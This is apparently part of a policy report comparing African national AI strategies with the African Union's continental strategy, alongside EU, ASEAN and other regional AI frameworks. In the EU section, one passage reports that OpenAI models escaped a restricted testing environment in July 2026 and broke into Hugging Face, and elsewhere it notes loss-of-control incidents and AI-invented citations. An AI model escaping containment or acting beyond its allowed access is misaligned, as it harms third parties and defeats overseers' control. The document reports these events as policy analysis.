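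The best candidate for borrowed wording is "Local First", the first of the Union's guiding principles, because Kenya includes a "local first approach" among its own. The Union means that AI in Africa should address African problems through African solutions. Kenya means that it should favour Kenyan talent, resources and products, and its plan includes a review of procurement rules so that the government buys Kenyan AI products first. If Kenya did take the phrase from the Union, this is localisation as Acharya described it, because Kenya narrowed the meaning of "local" from the continent to the country. A Nigerian company selling software in Nairobi would count as local under the Union's principle but not under Kenya's. However, the phrase is common enough that Kenya could have come up with it independently.

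Kenya wants to use one African Union project, the African Continental Free Trade Area, to support its planned hardware industry and export chips to the rest of the continent. The free trade area is based on a treaty and predates the Union's AI strategy, so the Union's trade policy may have done more for Kenya's AI plan than the Union's AI policy did.

On this evidence, Kenya fails the third part of the test, or at best barely passes because of two words. Officials may still have used the continental strategy in ways a published plan would not show, for instance to persuade a reluctant treasury that AI deserved attention.

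### Nigeria, Ghana, Zimbabwe, Gabon and South Africa

Nigeria wrote its strategy at almost the same time as the African Union. The government started in August 2023 and brought together more than 100 experts for a drafting workshop in Abuja in April 2024, before the Union's draft was circulating. It published the strategy in August 2024. Within six weeks of the Union's decision in Accra, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) was offering Nigeria's strategy as a case study for others carrying out the continental one. Nigeria could have taken little from the Union's final text in that time. CNTI found that it also had UNESCO, OECD and American sources to draw on.

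By October 2022, before the African Union's continental strategy existed, Ghana had a draft national AI strategy for 2023 to 2033. It prepared the draft with GIZ, the policy research group The Future Society and, as its regional partner, Smart Africa rather than the Union. The Union's annex places Ghana among the countries that had taken "significant steps" towards an AI policy. Ghana is a good country for comparing drafts because the Union cannot be responsible for anything the government had already written in 2022.

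**Zimbabwe** released its national AI strategy after the African Union's, so it could have drawn on the continental one. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched the national strategy, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026 (Sibanda, 2026, *Zimbabwe eyes AI-driven public services*). In November, the Cabinet approved a charter to implement it (The Zimbabwe Mail, 2026, *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter*). The charter sets ethical rules, oversight mechanisms and a complaints process, and the information minister, Zhemu Soda, said that it introduces binding commitments (Telecompaper, *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*). Every ministry and agency must now appoint an AI liaison officer and write an implementation plan (Whitehead, December 2026, *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer*).

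The government presents the charter as a way to carry out its own national strategy, so the charter fully domesticates that strategy, and any influence from the Union would be indirect. The complaints process matches the Union's wish that people should know how to complain about an AI system, but it is also one of the first things any drafter of an ethical charter would think of. If Zimbabwe set up a public register of AI systems and incidents, that would be much stronger evidence of the Union's influence.

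**Gabon** is on neither of the Union's 2024 lists, one of countries that had an AI strategy and the other of countries well on the way to one. Its officials were reviewing a draft in November 2026, more than two years after the Union adopted its strategy. Gabon therefore passes the first part of the test more clearly than Nigeria or Ghana, but it also had more of other countries' plans to borrow from, which makes the third part harder to pass. The final text may differ from the draft, and a reference to the Union is among the easiest things to add late.

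**South Africa** published a policy framework in August 2024, a month after the Union's decision, and a full draft AI policy for public comment in April 2026. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft later that month after journalists found that its reference list included articles that do not exist, probably invented by an AI model. This matters for the second part of the test because it shows that a citation of the continental strategy is poor evidence that anyone in the ministry read it.

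### Who writes the plans

Foreign partners paid for much of the work on Kenya's strategy, but Kenyans also took part in it. Participants in three large workshops voted for a smaller working group, which then met six times with the drafters. The government also ran interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings in county innovation hubs and an online survey, and presented the result at two further workshops. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international body, led much of this consultation. Some interviewees complained that donors coordinated poorly and that large technology companies had too much influence, and the government printed these complaints in the strategy.

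Assessments of how ready a country is for AI also influence national plans, though less visibly. *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines four African states and argues that global assessments often dismiss work these countries are already doing. It calls for assessments that take account of local resources and governance problems. This criticism matters when ministries draft strategies because they can easily treat a low score as a problem to fix, which gives whoever designs the assessment some say in the plan. Kenya's drafters relied on two assessments, from UNESCO and the consultancy Oxford Insights. They reported the same Oxford Insights score, 40.19%, for both the country's infrastructure and its government's readiness, which looks like a copying error and suggests that nobody checked the numbers closely.

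Thompson Kwarkye's 2025 study of Ghana and Rwanda, *We Know What We Are Doing*, gives local officials more credit. It describes policies that governments negotiated with foreign partners. Officials used the partners' money and technical advice to pursue national aims, such as Rwanda's ambition to become a centre for AI in Africa. This is close to Acharya's account. Both countries drafted their policies before the continental strategy existed, so the study is evidence of how African governments handle donors, and only indirectly of how they would handle the Union.

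Officials can adapt a regional strategy to their country and still leave out the public. Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy copy paste* accepts that copying can be useful where expertise is scarce, but criticises Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation for vague provisions and weak enforcement. It quotes Kiito Shilongo, a policy fellow at Mozilla, who warns that the greater danger may be policies written without meaningful participation from the people they are meant to protect. A regional strategy cannot provide that participation. The African Union asks governments to consult the public when they write their plans, but a ministry could meet this request with an online form that few people outside the capital see.

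## How much of the safety content is adopted and carried out

African governments have included a good deal of safety content in their AI strategies. Most of it covers disinformation, privacy and bias, and very little covers loss of control. It is harder to tell how much of it they carry out, but there is far more evidence of training courses and data centres than of AI systems being checked for dangers.

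### Near-term and structural safety

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) compared what African governments publish about AI's benefits with what they publish about its risks. They hand-coded 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They did the same for the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and for the Union's continental strategy.

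They divide AI safety into two parts. "Proximate" safety covers near-term harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" safety, which includes loss of control, covers longer-term dangers: a few companies or states gaining too much power through AI, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

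Governments need different tools for near-term and structural harms. A parliament can outlaw faked election recordings, and a regulator can fine a bank whose credit model discriminates against women. But stopping a company abroad from training a system it can't control would take cooperation between governments. Near-term harms can also make structural ones worse. If disinformation goes unchecked, for instance, voters may be less able to hold a government to account when it abuses AI.

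The scheme does not cover everything in the summit declarations. For example, a central worry for the ministers at Seoul was that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and such a model fits neither category well.

People also disagree about what "safety" should cover. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued in Geneva that safety travels with the technology when countries align on how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, objected that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. Any rating of national strategies also depends on how safety is defined. A reader who cared only about loss of control would probably rate nearly all of them low.

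### Ratings of thirteen strategies

Iluobe and Selvan found a strong emphasis on development in all thirteen national strategies. On safety, they rated six strategies low, one medium, four medium-high and two high. They rated the African Union's text medium-high, higher than seven of the national strategies.

The table gives their safety ratings for strategies and for speeches and other statements. Most of the years come from the OECD. Some differ by a year from the dates that governments or the African Union give, but both dates fall on the same side of July 2024, when the African Union adopted its own strategy.

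| Country | Year of strategy | Before or after July 2024 | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 2022 | Before | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ghana | 2023 | Before | Medium-high | Medium |
| Benin | 2023 | Before | Low | Not rated |
| Senegal | 2023 | Before | Low | Not rated |
| South Africa | 2024 (August) | After | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2025 | After | Low | Low |
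| Kenya | 2025 | After | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Nigeria | 2025 | After | High | Medium |
| Egypt | 2020, updated 2025 | Unclear | Low | Not rated |
| Ethiopia | 2024 | Unclear | Medium-high | Low |
| Mauritania | 2024 | Unclear | Low | Not rated |
| Zambia | 2024 | Unclear | Low | Low |
| Morocco | Not listed | Unclear | High | High |

The safety rating measures how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are in a document, so a strategy can rate high without mentioning frontier AI. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. Kenya's, rated medium-high, covers job losses, the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from local data with little local benefit. These are mostly near-term concerns. Iluobe and Selvan say Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks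 of advanced AI, but they found little sustained attention to structural safety anywhere.

Nine countries have ratings for both strategies and speeches. Safety is less prominent in the speeches in four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) and more prominent only in South Africa. Ethiopia has the largest drop, from medium-high to low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Officials may include safety in a strategy because international advisers expect it, while leaders use speeches to talk about what they care about most, but four countries are too few to establish this.

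The ratings have other weaknesses. Iluobe and Selvan had 35 statements from 11 sources, about three per source, and left some out because of language and translation problems. They did the coding themselves and report no check by an independent second reader. Their commentary groups Ethiopia with countries that focus much more heavily on adoption, although their table rates its strategy medium-high on safety. They also count twelve national strategies in the introduction but thirteen in the method and the table. These are small slips, but in a sample this size, changing one rating can alter the overall findings.

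They also state that they studied documents rather than what governments did. They warn that strategies often contain visionary language that goes beyond what a government can soon carry out.

### Do later strategies say more about safety?

If the African Union's strategy made governments take safety more seriously, strategies written after July 2024 should tend to be rated higher than earlier ones. We can check this roughly with the table if we count medium-high and high ratings as "strong".

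Two of the four strategies that clearly came before July 2024 have strong ratings, and so do two of the four that clearly came after.

That leaves five strategies. The OECD gives only the year for Ethiopia, Mauritania and Zambia, and does not list Morocco. Egypt has an old strategy and a new one, and Iluobe and Selvan do not specify which they rated. The result depends entirely on where these five go:

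- If Ethiopia and Morocco came after July 2024 and the other three before, the strong ratings rise from 2 of 7 (29%) to 4 of 6 (67%).
- If Ethiopia and Morocco came before and the other three after, they fall from 4 of 6 (67%) to 2 of 7 (29%).

The same ratings can therefore suggest that the Union's strategy helped a great deal or that it did harm.

Even the more flattering arrangement could easily be luck. Suppose someone wrote the thirteen ratings on cards, shuffled them and dealt six to the later group. Six of the thirteen cards are strong, so the chance that the later group would get at least four of them is

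$$\frac{\binom{6}{4}\binom{7}{2}+\binom{6}{5}\binom{7}{1}+\binom{6}{6}\binom{7}{0}}{\binom{13}{6}}=\frac{358}{1716}\approx 0.21$$

or about one in five. By the usual standards of statistics, that is far too likely for the difference to count as evidence of influence.

The comparison also does not show that the Union had no influence, because with only thirteen cases it could easily miss a moderate effect. Even a clear rise in ratings would not prove influence. Nigeria has the highest rating in the later group, but it published a draft of its 2025 strategy in August 2024, too soon to borrow much from the Union's text. Governments writing in 2025 had also had longer to watch chatbots spread and to hear from UNESCO, the OECD and one another.

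### From documents to action

Local researchers compile the Global Index on Responsible AI country by country, looking for evidence of action as well as documents. Segun and colleagues report that in the first edition, which uses data from late 2021 to late 2023, 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. This count is generous because work by a university or a campaign group was enough for a country to be included. Kenya was the only one of the 41 with evidence of a government framework, government action and work outside government.

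The second edition has data up to September 2025. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that five African countries had adopted new measures on AI safety: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. However, Iluobe and Selvan rated Côte d'Ivoire low on safety in both its strategy and its speeches. Either its government did more on safety than its strategy and speeches suggested, or the two teams define safety differently.

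Governments carry out their plans for skills much more often than their plans for ethics. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a press release from the index's publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, reports evidence of implementation for 65.52% of African policy frameworks on labour and skills, but for only 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. The ethics figure is only a rough guide to safety, because the index has a separate category for trust and safety, for which the press release gives no African rate. Some of the gap may also arise because evidence of a coding course is easier to find than evidence of a regulator examining a hospital's software without publicity.

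Few of the rules are binding. The Global Center on AI Governance counted 170 cases in which an African country had a framework for one of the index's topics, and 21% of these frameworks were legally enforceable. Le360 reports a much lower figure, 4.68%, because it also counts cases in which a country has no framework for a topic, which make up nearly four-fifths of the total. The two figures roughly agree, since about a fifth of all cases have a framework and about a fifth of those frameworks are binding.

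The OECD's case study of its Nairobi workshop, held with officials from 12 African countries in March 2026, describes several shortages that make it hard for governments to carry out their AI plans:

- **Money.** Governments have tight budgets, foreign aid is falling, and funding to monitor and maintain an AI system often runs out after the pilot.
- **Staff.** Trained people leave for jobs abroad, and regulators have little technical ability to assess risks specific to AI.
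- **Mandates.** Several ministries share responsibility for AI, and their coordination is at an early stage.
- **Monitoring.** Most countries are still setting up ways to track whether they are carrying out their strategies.

The OECD does not attribute these problems to particular countries or give budget figures, but it does describe selected national initiatives. It lists eight countries for AI skills and education, including Ghana for a programme to train a million coders. It lists only two for governance frameworks, Egypt and Rwanda, with Rwanda included for its ethics guidelines. None of the initiatives involves testing models for dangerous capabilities. The selection is not a full inventory, but it fits the pattern in the index.

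Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) highlights Kenya's billion-dollar budget and Senegal's costed plan, but finds that both countries lack strong legal enforcement and public monitoring. It rates Egypt and Ethiopia highest overall, partly because they have national councils and measurable milestones. A strategy's budget is only an estimate until the treasury releases the money, and it may include nothing for safety. No African government appears to have published a separate budget for AI safety or a report on how much of its strategy's safety content it has carried out.

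### Who knows that a policy exists?

People are unlikely to file complaints under an AI policy they have never heard of. In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked people in Ghana, Kenya, Namibia, Rwanda and Zambia whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy. 69% were unsure, 17% said no and 14% said yes.

The right answer was probably yes for most of them, because all of these countries except Namibia are on the OECD's list of countries with a strategy, and they supplied about 84% of the respondents. Ghanaians had some reason to be unsure. The OECD dates their country's strategy to 2023, but in 2024 the African Union still placed Ghana among the countries working towards a policy.

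The survey had 156 responses, 57.8% of them from Ghana and only about eight from Kenya and six from Zambia. Aryee and colleagues recruited people online through university networks, and the largest age group was 18 to 24. The survey therefore does not show that 69% of Africans are unsure. Awareness among the general public may be lower still, since people at universities are probably better informed about AI than most.

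### Rwanda's AI agency

Rwanda has gone further than most African countries in creating an institution to carry out its AI policy. Its Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). The agency, the country's first institution dedicated to AI, is meant to build on the 2023 national AI policy and speed up AI development, adoption and governance.

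On 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials at Rwanda's national AI agency to run operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda: National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026), the agency's mandate covers AI ethics and safety as well as government transformation, research, skills, industry, commercialisation and international partnerships. None of the three new posts is specifically for safety. The agency may still appoint someone to work on safety, but five months after its approval, its leadership posts covered its development tasks more clearly.

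The newspaper editorial *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (allAfrica, 2026) welcomed the agency as a way to bring together work now scattered across institutions. It called for clear mandates, measurable goals and adequate funding. Its tests of success were better information for farmers, more efficient healthcare, more competitive businesses and good jobs for young people, all of which the agency could achieve without examining any AI system for safety.

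Funding has followed the same priorities. Partners such as the Gates Foundation have backed Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub, an existing government programme, with about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly $17 million). The hub supports tools for health, education and farming, including AI-assisted diagnosis in maternal care. This is development work, but it would also be a sensible place to start on safety, because failing to detect a dangerous pregnancy can be fatal.

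Rwanda's emphasis on development is partly deliberate. About 70% of the substance of its 2023 policy concerns skills, a choice Moses Mugisha defends in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026). He argues that the country should train people before it writes rules, because regulators can hardly apply explicability, one of the policy's ethical principles, to a system they do not understand.

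An anecdote from Rwanda illustrates the shortage of people who can adapt language models. In allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a model to Kinyarwanda, the national language, and finding two people, neither of whom had free time for the rest of the year. This is one person's experience, but an agency that wanted to test models in Kinyarwanda would probably have to compete for the same two people.

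### Are poor countries right to put safety second?

The case for development before safety goes roughly like this:

1. A poor government has too little money and too few specialists to pursue development and AI safety at the same time.
2. Schools, clinics and electricity bring large and fairly certain benefits now.
3. The worst AI risks are uncertain and distant, and they arise in laboratories that a poor government cannot control.
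4. The government can add safety rules later without losing much by waiting.
5. Therefore it should put development first.

Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in a short version of this argument, that safety is "something of a luxury good", but think it is incomplete.

When few people have the necessary skills, safety and development compete for the same staff. If Kigali has two people who can adapt a language model, a month of safety tests takes them away from building a tool for farmers. The OECD calls the trade-off between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy, because predictable rules reduce uncertainty for companies and help the public trust their products. Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety largely artificial, and argue that technology firms help shape what governments prioritize. Both have a point about rules, but neither argument resolves the staff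 shortage.

Poverty does not explain the safety ratings well. Rwanda and Ethiopia are much poorer per person than Egypt, yet Iluobe and Selvan rated their strategies medium-high and Egypt's low. Writing about safety costs little, so this comparison shows more about what governments choose to mention than about what they can afford to do.

The benefits of schools, clinics and electricity are hard to dispute. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, has argued that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. His argument applies to all spending on AI, not just spending on safety. Once a government has decided to buy AI for its clinics, it can spend a little of the AI money on checking that the product works, without having to choose between safety and clinics.

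Critics of the development-first view have their strongest evidence against the claim that AI's risks are distant. Segun and colleagues describe altered audio clips and social media bots that worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. They also report that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. The Stimson Center (2026) argues that Africa receives more of AI's risks than its rewards, and mentions harmful data extraction and exploitative working conditions. These examples show that AI is already causing harm, but not that this harm is greater than the harm from lacking a clinic. Loss of control is also no longer purely hypothetical, given the incidents that leaders cited in the Call.

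Rwanda cannot make a Californian laboratory safe, but foreign laboratories may not find every danger that matters in Rwanda. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) argues that safety tests designed in Western settings can miss ways AI could cause severe harm in Africa, where weak infrastructure, overstretched government services and the number of languages all affect the risks. If so, a country that leaves all the testing to others will miss dangers that nobody else has much reason to look for.

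The claim that waiting does little harm is the hardest to judge. Iluobe and Selvan reply that once governments have built infrastructure, signed contracts and adopted standards, these are difficult to reverse. If a ministry runs its benefits system on one company's model for five years under a contract that does not allow an independent audit, demanding one in the sixth year will be expensive. This is plausible, but Iluobe and Selvan give no example of an African government in that position. Waiting also lets a country copy rules that have worked elsewhere and avoid those that failed.

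Mugisha's skills-first argument fits this point better than the luxury argument, because Mugisha treats training as preparation for regulation. The argument is sound only if some of the people Rwanda trains go on to work as regulators. If they all join start-ups or move abroad, Rwanda will have postponed safety without preparing for it.

The argument for putting development first is therefore a strong reason not to build a costly national laboratory for testing frontier models, which few African governments could staff. But it does little to justify skipping cheap precautions in systems that governments are already buying. For example, Rwanda's health ministry could require the supplier of a maternal-care tool to show how often the tool misses dangerous pregnancies among Rwandan patients before clinics use it.

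## Regional frameworks in Europe, Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean

The European Union has made AI law that its members must apply. Southeast Asian governments share a voluntary guide, Latin American governments have signed declarations on AI ethics, and Caribbean governments have little more than policy advice from a UN agency. These frameworks are listed roughly from most to least binding. However, legal obligations have not reliably made governments meet deadlines. In Europe, more governments met a voluntary AI deadline in 2019 than met a legal one in 2025.

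### The EU's Coordinated Plan

The EU began by making requests of its member states, much as the African Union did almost six years later. Its Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018 contained 60 measures, 43 for the European Commission and 17 for national governments. The Commission encouraged every member state to publish a national AI strategy by June 2019. It revised the plan in 2021 and named seven priority areas, including health, farming and transport.

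The Commission could only ask national governments to act, because the EU's treaties leave industrial policy and digital skills mainly to them. It relied on the open method of coordination, in which governments agree on common aims, compare their progress and learn from one another, without penalties for falling behind.

Ten of the 28 EU members had published a strategy by the mid-2019 deadline, according to *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), an assessment by the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money. The ten included Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. Five of them had published before the plan existed, so it can have prompted at most five governments to act on time. By mid-2023, 23 of the 27 remaining members had a strategy, with Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania the exceptions.

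The auditors' findings on what happened after publication are more worrying. The plan set targets of a total of €20 billion in public and private investment for 2018 to 2020 and €20 billion a year over the following decade. Nobody divided the target among the members or specified how to measure it. Nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year targets for public spending on AI. European investment passed the first target, but the gap with the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, and the Commission did not raise the target in response.

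Monitoring was also limited. The plan provided for annual reviews, but neither the Commission nor its group of national experts carried them out. The Commission wrote one internal report, in 2022, which covered some of its own actions but left out its recommendations to member states. Its research service published three reports comparing national strategies and then stopped. One comparison found that the sectors governments favoured only partly matched the EU's seven, but nobody followed this up.

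The European Court of Auditors concluded that the Commission had no way of knowing what each country was contributing. The EU has a framework linking national climate plans to common targets, so it could have built one for AI without making the plan binding. When the auditors recommended better targets and indicators, the Council of the EU agreed these were needed but did not want them to create extra burdens for member states. However, measuring each country's contribution would probably require asking all 27 governments for figures.

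The EU had a large permanent staff for this work, and the Commission had committed about €1 billion a year to AI research and innovation from 2021. The African Union plans to review its own strategy in 2027 with far fewer staff and far less money.

### What the AI Act requires of Malta and Luxembourg

The EU AI Act of 2024 replaced some of these requests with legal duties. Each country still needs somebody to enforce them.

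The EU AI Act divides uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as certain kinds of manipulation. High-risk uses are legal if the system meets requirements, including ones on data quality and human oversight. Examples include software that ranks job applicants and an AI component that keeps a lift from falling. Most other systems have light duties or none.

Malta and Luxembourg have fewer than a million people each, and the Act requires the same institutions of them as of Germany:

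1. A market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, hears complaints and can impose penalties.
2. A notifying authority, which approves and supervises the private bodies that test and certify some high-risk products.
3. A single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other members.
4. A published list of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission. These bodies can demand documents about high-risk systems.
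5. Access to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems before selling them. Several countries can share one.

A government may give these jobs to existing offices, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk and tracks the Act, notes that the authorities must be independent and have adequate money, staff and infrastructure. Market surveillance authorities can ask for a system's training data and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They need staff who can read source code to make much use of it.

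Malta gave most of its AI regulatory duties to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. Under the Government of Malta's *Legal Notice 226 of 2025* (2025), the agency is a market surveillance authority, a notifying authority and the contact point, and it has sole responsibility for the sandbox. A second notice, which the IDPC's *AI Regulations come into force* (2025) dates to 10 October 2025, made Malta's data protection commissioner responsible for certain high-risk systems. These include systems that the police use, according to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Artificial Intelligence*.

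Luxembourg chose a similar arrangement but took longer to do so. In December 2024, its government introduced a bill that would make the data protection commission the main market surveillance authority and contact point, with three other offices as notifying authorities. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still classed the country as partly ready, although it had been on time with its voluntary strategy in 2019.

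The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models across the Union, so neither country has to supervise the developers of frontier models. Malta can therefore apply the Act without staff who know how to test a model for loss of control. No other regional organisation relieves its small members of this work in a similar way.

The AI Office is small for its task. Its safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Act also has a gap, because it generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release. When OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it was therefore unclear whether the EU could act. The non-binding Paris Declaration of November 2026 goes further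 than the binding Act on this point, because developers promised shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use.

### A legal deadline that most members missed

EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, and others had announced a choice without putting it into law.

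Progress after the deadline was slow. Euronews (2025) reported that by mid-September the Commission had published contact points for some of the 27 countries, and a repost of the article names seven. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight on the list in March 2026. The Commission marked three of the eight entries, including Luxembourg's, as awaiting a final national decision. The list was also out of date, since it omitted Malta, which had named its authority months earlier.

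According to the fullest count, by the Future of Life Institute, nine EU member states had named both types of authority by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had named neither.

These figures include members that finished late. Of the nine, Finland, Italy and Slovenia completed their legislation only after August 2025. Malta was almost certainly late too, because the notice naming its main authority is numbered just before the one dated 10 October. At most five members could therefore have met the deadline in full: Cyprus, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland and Lithuania.

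Population does not explain which members were late. Of the five most populous, only Italy had finished by June 2026, while Germany, France, Spain and Poland still had bills or appointments pending. Cyprus finished by giving all three roles to a single commissioner, while Ireland spread the work over 15 existing bodies. Small governments may find it easier to agree on which ministry should be responsible, but Estonia, a small country known for its digital public services, had appointed nobody.

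Ten governments met the voluntary 2019 deadline and at most five met the legal one, but the tasks were very different. A ministry can publish a strategy by itself, whereas creating an authority that can fine companies usually requires a statute, a budget and the agreement of rival ministries. Governments did eventually fulfil an easier legal duty. All 27 had named their fundamental-rights bodies by June 2026, mostly by listing existing offices.

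Another advantage of a legal duty is that it does not lapse if governments later lose interest. The Commission can open an infringement procedure, which starts with a formal letter and can end with a fine from the EU's Court of Justice. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission sent such letters that month to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name authorities properly under a deforestation law, almost three years after the December 2023 deadline. If the Commission moved at the same speed on AI, its first letters would go out in about June 2028.

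### The delays of 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to delay its main rules on high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as lifts moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. Governments also got another year, until August 2027, to set up their regulatory sandboxes. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the stand-alone rules would have applied.

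The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay in the high-risk rules to the late preparation of technical standards and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities and arrangements for certifying AI systems. Governments that were late therefore contributed to the delay, but it affected them less than those that were ready on time. Malta's authorities, for example, could use their powers from 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules they had prepared to enforce were still 16 months away. Until then, they can act against banned practices.

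The missing standards were a better justification for the delay. A company that makes hiring software needs to know how accurate the software must be, and standards bodies had not finished settling such details. Enforcing the rules anyway would have penalized companies because the standards were late.

The amendment loosened some rules but also added bans, from December 2026, on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It softened one duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

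### Why countries outside the EU copy its rules

A country that wants to join the EU must adopt the whole body of EU law, so it will need the institutions that the AI Act requires. The Commission reports every year on how far each candidate's laws match the EU's, and a government that delays this work until the end has to pass many laws at once. Even Montenegro, which has only slightly more people than Malta, would need an office able to inspect AI systems by the day it joined.

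Trade is a second reason for governments to adopt rules similar to the Act. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so a software firm in Belgrade with customers in Vienna must already comply. If Serbia adopted different rules, the firm would have to follow both sets.

Copying the Act early is risky for a candidate country, which has no vote on the rules. A government that had copied the 2024 dates into national law would have found them out of date in July 2026. A government may also copy duties that its regulators cannot yet enforce. It is probably sensible to set up and train the authorities first, since every version of the Act needs them.

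The EU also influences AI policy in Norway, which is not a candidate for membership. Norway takes part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area, and in June 2026 the EU and its partners were still examining whether to add the AI Act to that arrangement. Norway had no legal duty to act, but it had chosen its communications authority as coordinator and was preparing a national law, according to the Future of Life Institute.

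### ASEAN's voluntary guide

Southeast Asia's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is voluntary for companies and governments, and the region has no body that could pass a binding law like the EU's AI Act.

The guide is more practical than most regional texts. Okolo and Raji list its seven principles, which include transparency, fairness, safety and accountability and closely resemble the OECD's. They note that it also includes case studies and a template for assessing risk, which the African Union's strategy lacks. A bank in Manila, for example, could use the template without waiting for a ministry to act.

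Under the guide, an organisation judges how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, then decides how closely people should supervise the system. A low-risk system, such as one that recommends films, can run with very little oversight. A medium-risk system needs a person to step in at certain points. In a high-risk case, such as a medical diagnosis, a person must stay in control throughout. Unlike EU law, the guide does not rule out any uses entirely.

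In January 2025, ASEAN ministers endorsed a supplement to the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics that covers the risks of generative AI, including false answers, deepfakes and copyright infringement. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia had promoted while it chaired the organisation. The network gives countries without an AI safety institute a way to share methods and expertise. Singapore also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so it can share testing methods between the two networks. Neither the supplement nor the ASEAN network gives anyone the power to make developers submit models for testing.

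### Singapore, Vietnam and Cambodia

Singapore probably influenced the guide more than the guide influenced Singapore. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, five years before the guide, and both match human oversight to the severity and likelihood of harm. Singapore also hosted the ministers' meeting that endorsed the guide. Egypt's relationship to the African Union strategy was similar, but the evidence for borrowing is stronger because the Egyptian and African Union texts share an unusual detail as well as broad headings.

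Singapore relies mostly on voluntary tools at home. It offers companies its AI Verify toolkit and has issued guidance on generative AI. But it makes binding rules for particular problems, such as its 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections.

Vietnam's national AI strategy dates from 2021, before the ASEAN guide, so the guide did not prompt it. In December 2025 the National Assembly passed a general AI law, which took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk, an idea that Vietnamese drafters could have taken from the ASEAN guide, the EU AI Act or both. Its penalties make it look more like the European model, but that resemblance does not show which source the drafters used.

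Cambodia, one of ASEAN's poorer members, completed an AI readiness assessment with UNESCO in 2025 and was still preparing its first national AI strategy that year. A ready-made template is more useful to a ministry at that stage than to Singapore, which wrote an earlier version. Cambodian officials would still need people who can judge whether a company has filled in the template honestly. Okolo and Raji expect differences in wealth, readiness and democratic values to hinder the guide's use across the region.

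Vietnam is the best evidence that the voluntary ASEAN guide did not hold back binding law, since it passed its own law less than two years after ministers endorsed the guide. Thailand and several other Asian governments also had drafts of binding rules in circulation. It is still plausible that the guide held back legislation, because a government that has endorsed it can tell campaigners that it has dealt with AI, and companies can argue that a national statute would break up a regional market.

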